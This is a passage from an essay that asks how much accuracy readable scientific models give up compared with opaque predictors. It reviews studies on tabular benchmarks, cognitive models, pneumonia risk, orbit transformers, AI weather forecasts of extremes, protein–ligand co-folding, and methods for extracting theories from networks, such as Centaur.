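The benchmark also gives each method an Elo rating, as in chess. A 400-point lead means winning about ten times out of eleven (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, *TabArena*, 2025). Kumo-Tabular leads the linear model by 704 points on numbers and 457 on categories. Forests, to which Breiman gave an A+, lead linear models by only 13 points on categories. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks couldn't make progress on noisy problems. These results make that claim hard to defend as a general rule, though some of the 142 datasets may have little noise.

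But the linear model is the only clearly readable method in the ranking, and Rudin herself considers linear models too simple. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. Symbolic regression and explainable boosting machines (which add up one curve per variable and a few terms for pairs of variables) were best at predicting numbers, while linear models came near the bottom. Most of the methods predicted categories about equally well. The 24.5% in the table therefore probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable method to predict numbers.

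A smaller comparison in *XNNTab* (2025) includes decision trees. It uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms. On five of the seven datasets, the better of a decision tree and logistic regression scored within 0.05 of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method. On the other two, it trailed by 0.10 and 0.19.

Some new models are designed to be readable with almost no loss of accuracy. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a pretrained network so that each prediction is a weighted average of known cases. On 55 datasets, the modified network's accuracy was within 0.12 points of a comparable opaque version's. In a medical application, a user can see which earlier patients influenced a prediction. This makes the model easier to inspect but not comprehensible, because an opaque network still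 determines which patients count as similar.

### Choices by people, rats and flies

In a common experiment on learning, a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options that pay off at different rates. Psychologists often model this with a running value *Q* for each option. After a reward *r*, the value changes by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where α is the speed of learning. With α at 0.2, a reward of 1 moves a value of 0.5 to 0.6. The rule is easy to understand, but larger neural networks often predict the next choice better.

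Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, to model the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies. For each species, it found programs that predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written, and people could still read them as hypotheses about how the learner works. The researchers selected the programs mainly for accuracy, though the search also produced simpler programs that predicted less well. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a newer system, DataDIVER, that rewards programs for being short as well as for fitting the data.

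Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead shrank the network. On six tasks of this kind, networks of one to four units often beat the classical models and matched larger networks. With so few units, researchers can study how each reward changes the network's state. At least on these tasks, much of the earlier accuracy gap was due to the particular theories psychologists had written down, and closing it didn't require giving up comprehensibility.

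### The asthma pattern

Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using records of about 14,000 people. Their readable model was a generalized additive model with some pairs of variables added:

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(blood pressure) + … + a few terms for pairs

Each *f* in the readable model is a curve or step that a doctor can look at. The researchers measured accuracy by how often a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The readable model scored about 86%, a random forest 85% and logistic regression 84%, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy.

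The model also predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. The pattern was real in the records because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. In the 1990s, researchers had trained an accurate neural network on the same data. They decided against using it on patients after a separate rule-learning program found the asthma pattern, because the network might have learned that pattern and others like it that nobody had noticed.

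With the additive model, doctors can find the asthma term and remove it. Removing it would probably make the model slightly less accurate on held-out records from the same hospitals, because the asthma patients in those records also received intensive care. An objective based only on predictive accuracy would therefore favour keeping the dangerous term.

### Proteins

For protein structure, requiring comprehensibility seems to reduce accuracy a lot. In a blind test in 2020, half of AlphaFold 2's predictions placed the protein's backbone within about 1 ångström of its measured position, which is less than the width of an atom. The next best group, which also used neural networks, had a median error of 2.8 ångströms. In 1990, King and a colleague published readable rules for a much easier task, sorting each link of the protein chain into one of three local shapes. Those rules were right about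 60% of the time.

A compact theory of protein folding exists. A protein generally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, and physicists know the forces between its atoms. But predicting the shape from this theory means simulating thousands of atoms over billions of tiny time steps. In 2011, a team used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins, the largest with 80 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape of a chain of several hundred amino acids in minutes, but it has about 93 million fitted parameters, and no theory that people can read has matched its accuracy across proteins in general.

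The conditions that favour simple models are mostly absent here. The same sequence usually folds into the same shape, so there is little noise to hide a simple model's mistakes. Hundreds of links affect one another, and no short list of meaningful variables summarizes them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to theory, because AlphaFold predicts the final shape and a theory of folding should also explain how the chain gets there. Nor has anyone shown that a compact and equally accurate theory is impossible. (Ordinary test scores can also flatter opaque predictors, as weather models and structure predictors have shown on unusual cases.)

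Builders of automated science should therefore expect the accuracy lost by requiring a readable model to vary with the type of problem. For loans, rearrests and many medical risks, where outcomes are noisy and the variables are already meaningful, the loss is often a point or two, and sometimes nothing. Where a short law governs the system, as with the planets, the readable model can be the more accurate one, provided the search finds it. The loss is large for problems like protein folding and image recognition, which have little noise and a great many interacting parts. A problem can also change type as instruments improve, because better measurements separate models that had seemed equally accurate. The most accurate may turn out to be a law like Kepler's or a predictor that nobody can read.

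## Does an accurate predictor know the law behind its data?

A predictor that nobody can read might still encode the right law in its weights. If accurate predictors usually did, scoring accuracy alone would be less of a worry, because people could look for the law afterwards. Researchers can test this without reading the weights, by giving a network a second task that uses the same law and seeing how well it does. For example, a physicist can use Newton's mechanics to work out the force on a planet as well as to predict its orbit.

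### Good orbits, bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran this test on a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 109 million weights. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained the transformer to predict each position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 1/6,000 of the squared error from repeating a planet's last position.

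The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it further on a small set of new examples. This time it had to output the force on a planet. They first used the planets of our own solar system and supplied 1% of the true forces. The predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, and ran PySR on its predictions to see what law of gravity they implied. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples:

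| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 ÷ sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) ÷ (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 ÷ m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. They are the best fits PySR could find, with sines, cosines and exponentials among its building blocks, to predictions that match no simple formula. They shouldn't be read as laws that the network follows. But the method itself works. Vafa and colleagues also tried it on a crude comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities and based each answer on the two most similar examples. From that model's predictions, PySR recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

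One could object that the task was unfair because the force on a planet depends on its mass, but its orbit holds no clue to that mass, which cancels out of the equation of motion. The researchers tried to compensate by including two force values from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The objection doesn't apply to the test on our own solar system, where they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the mass. The network only had to predict forces that pointed at the Sun and weakened correctly with distance, and it still did poorly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions should reveal both masses, but the resulting formula, m₁ ÷ exp(r), was still wrong.

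Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the test on three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, and most of the results were poor. The prompt didn't say the numbers were forces, and the models had only ten force values per solar system. Newer models have recovered altered laws of gravity from their own experiments in NewtonBench, so this part of the evidence is now weak.

### The inductive bias probe

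Forces are only one of many quantities that a network could compute from a planet's state. Vafa and colleagues based a more general test on inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to prefer some kinds of pattern over others when it has few examples. If a network has learned Newton's mechanics, it should prefer patterns that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

The probe is easiest to follow in a toy world of theirs, where a marker moves along a row of five squares. It starts on square 1, and each move is left, right or stay. A network first learns to predict the next move from millions of examples. Then the probe runs as follows:

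1. Label each square 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 short examples, each a sequence of moves with the label of the square where it ends.
3. Have the network label new sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Compare the copies' labels for pairs of sequences.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on square 2, so a network that tracks the square should always give them the same label. "Right, right" ends on square 3, so its label should differ from theirs in about half the copies. One score measures whether the network treats sequences with the same end point alike, and another measures whether it distinguishes sequences with different end points. Both run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

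Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network, and all five picked a legal next move every time. But the transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The scores were higher with fewer squares.

For orbits, each fine-tuning set uses a different random weighted sum of the quantities in Newton's equations as its label. The researchers compared the transformer with a model that works directly from those quantities. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

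They also trained networks on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players place and flip two-coloured pieces. The transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9% of the time. Its probe scores were 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training did not improve the first ability and made the second worse.

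The reason seems to be the training objective. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, so a network can predict moves without distinguishing the boards. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The networks had still learned something useful about the board. The fine-tuned transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the time if it had first trained on games, and 75.4% if it hadn't.

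### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, first attributed the failure on orbits to the way the network received positions. Vafa's team had cut each axis into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The symbols don't show that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from the data.

The network had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues examined it with a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that matches a known quantity. The best match to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, though they concede that a network could store positions in a form that a weighted sum can't detect. In a simpler test, the error in the learned map shrank with more data but grew with more bins. By their formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much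 data to keep the map equally accurate.

They therefore made three changes, on simpler data with one planet, a star of fixed mass and a single time step.

- The network received positions as ordinary numbers instead of symbols. Its small errors then built up as it fed its own predictions back in, and the planet often fell into the star or flew away.
- They added random noise to the positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted better than the binned version at every size of dataset they tried.
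- They shortened the history that the network could see, from 100 positions to two.

The first two changes were not enough to make the network learn Newton's forces. When the network was given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, but they recovered the length, width and direction of the orbit's ellipse much more accurately, with an R² of about 0.998. The network had apparently learned Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses, and made its predictions by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

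With only two positions, the pattern reversed. The match to the force rose to 0.999, and the match to the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason lies in Newton's equation of motion, which for a short time step Δt gives

next position ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³) × current × Δt²

where positions are measured from the star. Two points don't fix an ellipse, but they are enough for this formula, and the last term is the effect of the force.

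The bins were also too coarse for the task. With a step of one week, the force term in the formula is about 0.0145 astronomical units for Earth. The bins covered 100 units, and each was 0.0143 wide. Gravity's effect on three successive weekly positions was therefore about one bin for Earth and a twenty-seventh of a bin for Jupiter. A network could hardly work out the force from neighbouring points, and would probably have done better using longer stretches of the orbit.

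Vafa's result shows only that one transformer, trained on data in an awkward form, didn't learn forces. Others might still learn them. A network could also predict orbits without forces and without relying on unrelated tricks, since an ellipse is a correct and very general description of an orbit.

But the reply makes accuracy look like a worse guide to the mechanism. The networks given long histories predicted more accurately over many steps than those that computed forces, because noise has less effect on an ellipse fitted to many points. A program that selected for accuracy would have kept the networks that fitted ellipses and discarded those that computed forces. Liu and colleagues limited the history to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation. Also, their evidence comes from linear probes, which can show that a network encodes the force but not that it would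 use the force in a new task.

Other work has extracted physical structure from predictive networks. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports a network trained on simulated orbits whose internal frequencies vary with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) builds the general equations of mechanics into a network and obtains forces among three particles to within about 2%. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks* (2026), networks trained to predict motion came close to encoding quantities that stay constant along a path, as energy does. However, the encoded values varied two to three times as much at energies outside the training range as at energies within it.

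*Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) points out that building more physics into a model helps it extrapolate when the assumed physics is true, but can hide the effect researchers were hoping to find.

### Storms stronger than any in the data

The weather sometimes does things it has not done before, and then it may matter whether a weather model contains the laws of physics. Otherwise, a forecaster may not care, provided the model works.

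In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed every cyclone of Category 3 or above (the scale ends at 5) from one version's data. That version couldn't forecast the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023 that they tested it on. It was about as accurate as the other versions on global weather, so an average score would have hidden the problem. Versions whose data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin could still forecast them there with some skill, presumably because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

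A real storm gave a similar result. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, when the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that GraphCast had applied what it learned from heavier storms in other places, instead of extrapolating. They call this translocation. They trained GraphCast further on data in which they capped the rain from similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm and left Dubai's own records unchanged. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, while its forecast of the winds and pressures stayed good.

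This goes beyond memorizing each place's weather, and it's useful for regions with few records. But it doesn't help with a storm stronger than any similar storm on record anywhere. GraphCast also underestimated rainfall well within that limit. It predicted peaks of 30 to 60 mm for five storms that each brought more than 90 mm, though its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. The researchers attribute part of this error to smoothing, which happens because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail.

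Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at some place on land broke the record for that month since 1979. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate than HRES, the European weather centre's physics-based model, on ordinary weather. On the records, HRES was more accurate at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the highest value in training. HRES calculates the weather from equations for the atmosphere, which have no such cap.

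Those AI models each gave a single forecast. Newer ones give a range of forecasts and do better on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on 178 cyclones. Google DeepMind's FGN gave better forecasts of a storm's position for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. The winds it forecast were still too weak, but their relation to pressure was nearly right, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the reference data, although its training never scored the two together. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the model has learned the mechanism.

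Better data can fix some of the wind problem. Earlier models were partly reproducing a fault in their training data, whose coarse grid blurs the strongest winds. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained a related model on global weather data plus a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the physics-based ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialized American physics-based model.

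Neither comparison isolates storms stronger than any in the training data, so neither overturns the finding about records. Zhang's team is running its own test on the newer type of model, according to Physics World.

### A drug that stays where it can't

Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits on a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. When the user specifies the binding site, AlphaFold 3 places the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position in about 93% of cases on a standard test. A traditional physics-based program does so in about 60% of cases.

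Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested models on cases where binding should no longer be possible. One case was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed either the ATP or all 11 amino acids whose side chains touch it, then ran four models on the altered versions. They also ran detailed physical simulations to estimate how often the ligand would stay in place.

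| Change | Time bound in simulation | Models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put ATP in the site |
| Remove the side chains that hold ATP | 42% | All four keep it there |
| Fill the site with bulky side chains | 0% | Two keep it fully inside, and the others move it but stay close |
| Replace each side chain with a dissimilar one | 0% | All four keep it in the site |
| Give ATP's negative tail a charge of +1 | 0% | Almost no change |
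| Give ATP's negative tail a charge of +3 | 0% | Two move it partly out, and two barely move it |

Removing the side chains is a weak test, because ATP still stayed in place 42% of the time in the simulation. The simulation is itself only a model, and in it ATP was outside the unaltered site 39% of the time. But a site full of bulky side chains has no room for ATP, and some of the predictions had overlapping atoms.

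CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the changes to the binding site on MEK1, a protein whose structure was not in the data. Three of the models again left the ligand nearly where it was, and the fourth had failed even on the unaltered protein. They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. For more than half of those it had predicted correctly, it kept the ligand in the same position after each kind of change. Its confidence scores didn't reliably identify the bad predictions.

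The likely cause is that the models rely heavily on the related proteins they look up in a database. Changing 11 of a protein's few hundred building blocks probably leaves the search results the same, so the models receive nearly the same information as before.

Some of the models did react to other changes. When the researchers attached small chemical groups to a sugar, one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of its binding site. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the sugar with one extra group still stayed bound 81% of the time, so Chai-1 probably moved it too soon. A prediction that changes in the right direction doesn't prove that the model has the correct physics.

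All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on these particular changes. But *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that the success of current methods still depends strongly on how closely a new complex resembles the training data.

### Which failures took a theory to find?

Researchers could have found most of the weather failures without a readable theory. Zhang's test only requires sorting the test cases by how far they exceed the training record. Sun's test requires leaving the strongest cyclones out of the training data and then testing on them, and anyone with data that run from weak to strong can do the same. Chemists can sort protein complexes by their similarity to the training data and see accuracy fall as similarity decreases. In each case, the failure was not visible in the average score but became visible with a better choice of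 test cases.

The physics-based model HRES does better on record-breaking weather because it contains the right equations, and it would do just as well if nobody understood them anymore. The program is huge, and no forecaster follows its calculations from start to finish, so comprehensibility doesn't quite explain its advantage. People's understanding mattered earlier, when they worked out the equations and decided to trust them in conditions nobody had observed.

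Formulas also fail outside their range, but a reader can often see where, especially if the formula comes with a derivation, as the ideal gas law does. Nobody could have found the soft cap in the AI weather forecasts by looking at the weights, so Zhang's team had to plot the errors. Reading a formula doesn't reveal every failure, though. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and nobody could tell this from m₁m₂/r². Astronomers found the discrepancy by stress-testing the theory against measurements.

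The predictions for the altered proteins could not be checked against existing data, because nobody had measured where ATP goes when its binding site is full. A laboratory could make each altered protein and find out, but this would be slow. The expected answers followed immediately from chemistry, which also suggested which changes to try. A theory is therefore useful even to people who only want good predictions, since it lets them check a predictor where they have no data.

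The orbit experiment depended most on theory. Vafa's transformer had passed the usual test on new solar systems. An engineer who knew no physics could have spotted one limit, that the network can't place a planet beyond 50 astronomical units because its bins end there. But the network's wrong forces were discovered only because somebody had it predict forces, which required Newton's theory. The inductive bias probe also requires a theory, since its users have to supply a candidate to test the network against, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't use the probe on a phenomenon that nobody has a theory of.

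## Can an opaque predictor be turned into a theory afterwards?

If Breiman's advice to put accuracy first and understanding second usually worked, people could score automated science on prediction alone and extract the theory from the best predictor later. Researchers in several fields have tried to learn something new from a predictor they couldn't interpret.

### Formulas for the parts of a network

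Symbolic regression copes badly with many inputs. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, got round this by training a neural network first and then searching for formulas that fit its parts:

1. Build the network from separate parts that match the structure of the problem. For bodies that act on one another, one part takes a pair of bodies and returns a list of numbers, the "message". The network adds up the messages that each body receives, and another part turns the total into a prediction.
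2. Train the whole network, with a penalty that discourages long messages.
3. Fit a formula to each part by symbolic regression.
4. Replace the parts with their formulas and refit the constants to the original data.

This makes the search much smaller. If each of two parts has a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means trying 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching separately means trying 2 billion formulas.

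Cranmer and colleagues first tried the method on simulated particles with known forces. For an inverse-square force in two dimensions, the messages were close to weighted sums of the true force components when the network was trained with the penalty (R² = 0.990), but not without it (R² = 0.004). The penalty failed for electrically charged particles, where the researchers had to limit the message to two numbers to get a good match. So whether they could find the force inside the network depended on how they had trained it.

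They then turned to a problem with no known formula. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using a simulation with 215,854 of them. For halo *i*, the extracted formula was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ ÷ (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) ÷ (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

Here *M* is a halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour *j*, and the seven *C*s are fitted constants. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for one that scientists designed by hand. Part of the new formula is easy to explain, since heavy and nearby neighbours should count for more. Cranmer and colleagues found its other differences from the hand-designed formula less clear and left them for a later study.

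They also repeated the whole procedure with the densest 20% of halos hidden, and got a formula of the same form.

| | Error on training halos | Error on hidden dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula was less accurate than the network on the training halos but much more accurate on the hidden ones, so choosing the model with the lower training error would have meant choosing the one that was less accurate on the hidden halos.

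In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to 30 years of motion of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They didn't give the network the masses, so it had to learn one number for each body along with the force. PySR then found Newton's law of gravitation. The network's masses were off by 9.1% on average, and refitting them using the formula reduced the error to 1.6%. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network did.

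Lemos and colleagues gave their network far more help than the orbit transformer had, so the two results are less opposed than they look. They built in Newton's second and third laws, so one part of the network could only represent a force and one number per body could only represent a mass. The orbits came from a NASA service that calculates positions with a model of gravity fitted to observations, so the data were cleaner than raw measurements and already followed the force law. The experiment shows that people can read a force law out of a network if they have already decided where in the network the force should be.

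For images, nobody can design the parts in this way, because a pixel has no meaning by itself. Soelistyo and Lowe, in *Discovering interpretable models of scientific image data with deep learning*, trained one network to compress microscope pictures of cells into 32 numbers. They then looked for a formula that tells dividing cells from resting ones. One of the best was

z₂₉(z₁₇² + z₂₁²) − exp(exp(z₃))

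A positive result means the cell is dividing. The researchers varied each number, looked at the resulting pictures, and saw that z₃ and z₂₉ describe the size of the cell's chromatin (its packed DNA) and the other two describe how elongated it is. Formulas like this were right 97.4% of the time on average, compared with 99.7% for an ordinary image network, so they made nearly nine times as many mistakes. An opaque network still computes the four numbers from the picture, so only the step from those numbers to the result is readable.

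### Letting the predictor find a theory's mistakes

Psychologists often have a readable theory already and want to know what it lacks. The obvious approach is to look at the cases where its predictions are furthest from the data. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why this works badly with large datasets. If *y* is the observed outcome, *g* the theory's prediction, *f* the true value and σ² the variance of the noise, then

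average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

Only the first term on the right is error in the theory, and the cases with the largest errors tend to be the ones with the most noise. Suppose 100 people answer each of 10,000 questions, and the true split on each is 50–50. Chance typically moves a result by 5 percentage points, but it will move the most extreme result by about 20. Someone checking the largest errors could easily miss that a theory is wrong by 10 points on a whole group of questions.

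Their remedy is to train an opaque predictor on the same data and compare the theory with the predictor instead. Where the two disagree most, the theory is probably missing something it could have predicted. A person looks for a pattern in those cases, adds it to the theory, and repeats the comparison until the two are about equally accurate. This only works if the predictor's own errors are small compared with the noise, so it takes a lot of data.

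Agrawal and colleagues tried this with 15 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should spare. Their theory gave each kind of person or animal a value, and added penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing the road illegally. Its predictions differed most from the data in a choice between four people and four pets. Of 649 participants, 99.4% had apparently let the car kill the people, whereas the theory predicted 11.5% and the neural network 16.8%. In 44 almost identical dilemmas, the figure was between 11% and 26%. Chance can't produce a gap that large among 649 people, so the record was probably faulty, and changing the theory to fit it would have made the theory worse.

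The largest disagreements with the network were more useful. In one, the car could stay on course and kill a person who was crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal that was crossing legally. The theory predicted that 70% of people would let the person die, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. The theory's two penalties together were larger than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that people come before animals, along with similar rules for age and other differences. After four rounds, the theory's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

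The gain of 1.2 points is weak evidence for the new rules, because the researchers chose them by looking at the data. They got much stronger evidence from three preregistered experiments on new people. In the first, participants chose whether to save a human or a dog, and in all 18 comparisons they saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. The second tested whether people blame children less for crossing illegally when no adult is with them, and 10 of its 12 predictions were correct. All eight predictions in the third were correct.

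### Centaur and the two experts' rules

The method needs a predictor trained on a lot of data about the same task, which most psychologists don't have. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built a general predictor, Centaur, by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared.

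Researchers used Centaur, an opaque predictor of human choices, to repair a theory of how people choose between two products when four experts of differing reliability approve or reject each one. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more approvals and follow the best expert if there is a tie. The Akaike information criterion, which penalizes poor fit and each fitted constant (lower is better), was 181.7 for this rule and 72.5 for Centaur. In all the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't, the person had chosen the product with fewer approvals because a more reliable expert had approved it.

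They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend. Each product's value became

σ × (approvals weighted 1, ½, ¼, ⅛) + (1 − σ) × (number of approvals)

where σ is a constant fitted to each person. Suppose only the best expert approves of product A, and only the two worst approve of product B. Counting approvals favours B by 2 to 1. For somebody with σ at 0.8, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.7, so A is the likelier choice. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and it fits on one line.

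Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two simple rules instead of using a weighted sum. Their formula doesn't support that, because the blend of the two rules is itself a weighted sum, with weights of 1, 1 − 0.5σ, 1 − 0.75σ and 1 − 0.875σ for the experts. A person who mixes the rules this way would make the same choices as a person who uses those weights directly. The weighted sum that the blend beat had fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the better fit may show only that people differ in how much they trust the best expert. The researchers also chose the blend after inspecting some of the choices on which they then scored it and, unlike Agrawal and colleagues, did not test it on new people.

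*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model can fit choices well and still misrepresent the process behind them. More experiments can help. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoCog, a system that uses no opaque predictor. Language models propose rival theories, design an experiment on which the rivals disagree, run it on people online and revise the losing theory. On the product task, five rounds with 250 people reduced the best theory's error about tenfold. The system still ended with two theories, one with a single set of weights and one in which people switch between rules. But in a version of the task where experts gave ratings on a scale, it proposed that people become less sensitive to a rating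 as the rating rises, and a preregistered study with new participants confirmed this.

Language models can also automate the repair. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the code of a readable theory and a list of the choices that Centaur predicted better than the theory did. After five rounds of revision, the average score was 80.7 and the best theory scored 71.7, the same as the theory repaired by hand.

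### Is Centaur a theory?

The NOMIS Foundation's *AI that thinks like us* announced Centaur as combining transparent explanation with reliable prediction. The researchers' own paper in Nature, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, gives a more careful description, in which turning Centaur into a unified theory is the next step.

Critics doubt that an opaque predictor can be turned into a theory. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms and rule things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but the predictive model Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the real one if its training data contained it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that the model lacks basic human limits and behaves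 implausibly when given absurd instructions.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows task instructions. They chose four tasks that Centaur predicts especially well and replaced each task's description with an instruction to always press the key J. A model that followed this instruction would have predicted people's choices badly. Centaur predicted them less well than with the original text, but still better than the specialized models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the sequence of keys people had pressed, Centaur still beat the specialized models on two tasks. Some of its accuracy therefore probably comes from people's habits, such as repeating or alternating keys, which are real human behaviour but reveal little about how people solve the task.

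Centaur isn't a theory in the sense used here, because it contains no account that anyone could dispute. It may not need to be one. Musslick (2025) compares such simulators to AlphaFold, which is useful even though it doesn't model how proteins fold. To help repair theories, Centaur only has to show which choices are predictable. But Liu and Ding's result matters for this use, because a theorist who tries to close every gap between a theory's predictions and Centaur's might end up modelling people's key-pressing habits.

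### Asking people what the predictor saw

Sometimes there is no existing theory to repair. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how judges in a North Carolina county decide whom to jail before trial. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. The quarter of defendants with the highest predictions were about 20 percentage points more likely to be jailed than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only about 5 points. Something in the face evidently influenced the judges, or was correlated with something that did, and familiar features like age, race and apparent trustworthiness explained only part of the relationship.

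To find out what it was, they used a second network that generates realistic faces. They started with an artificial face and changed it gradually so that the predicted chance of jail went up. Then they showed people pairs of faces from the two ends of this process and asked what the difference was. Many said one face was better groomed. The researchers had other people rate real mug shots for grooming, and found that judges did jail well-groomed defendants less often. They repeated the procedure to look for a difference other than grooming, and people said one face was heavier or fuller. Judges jailed defendants with fuller faces less often too.

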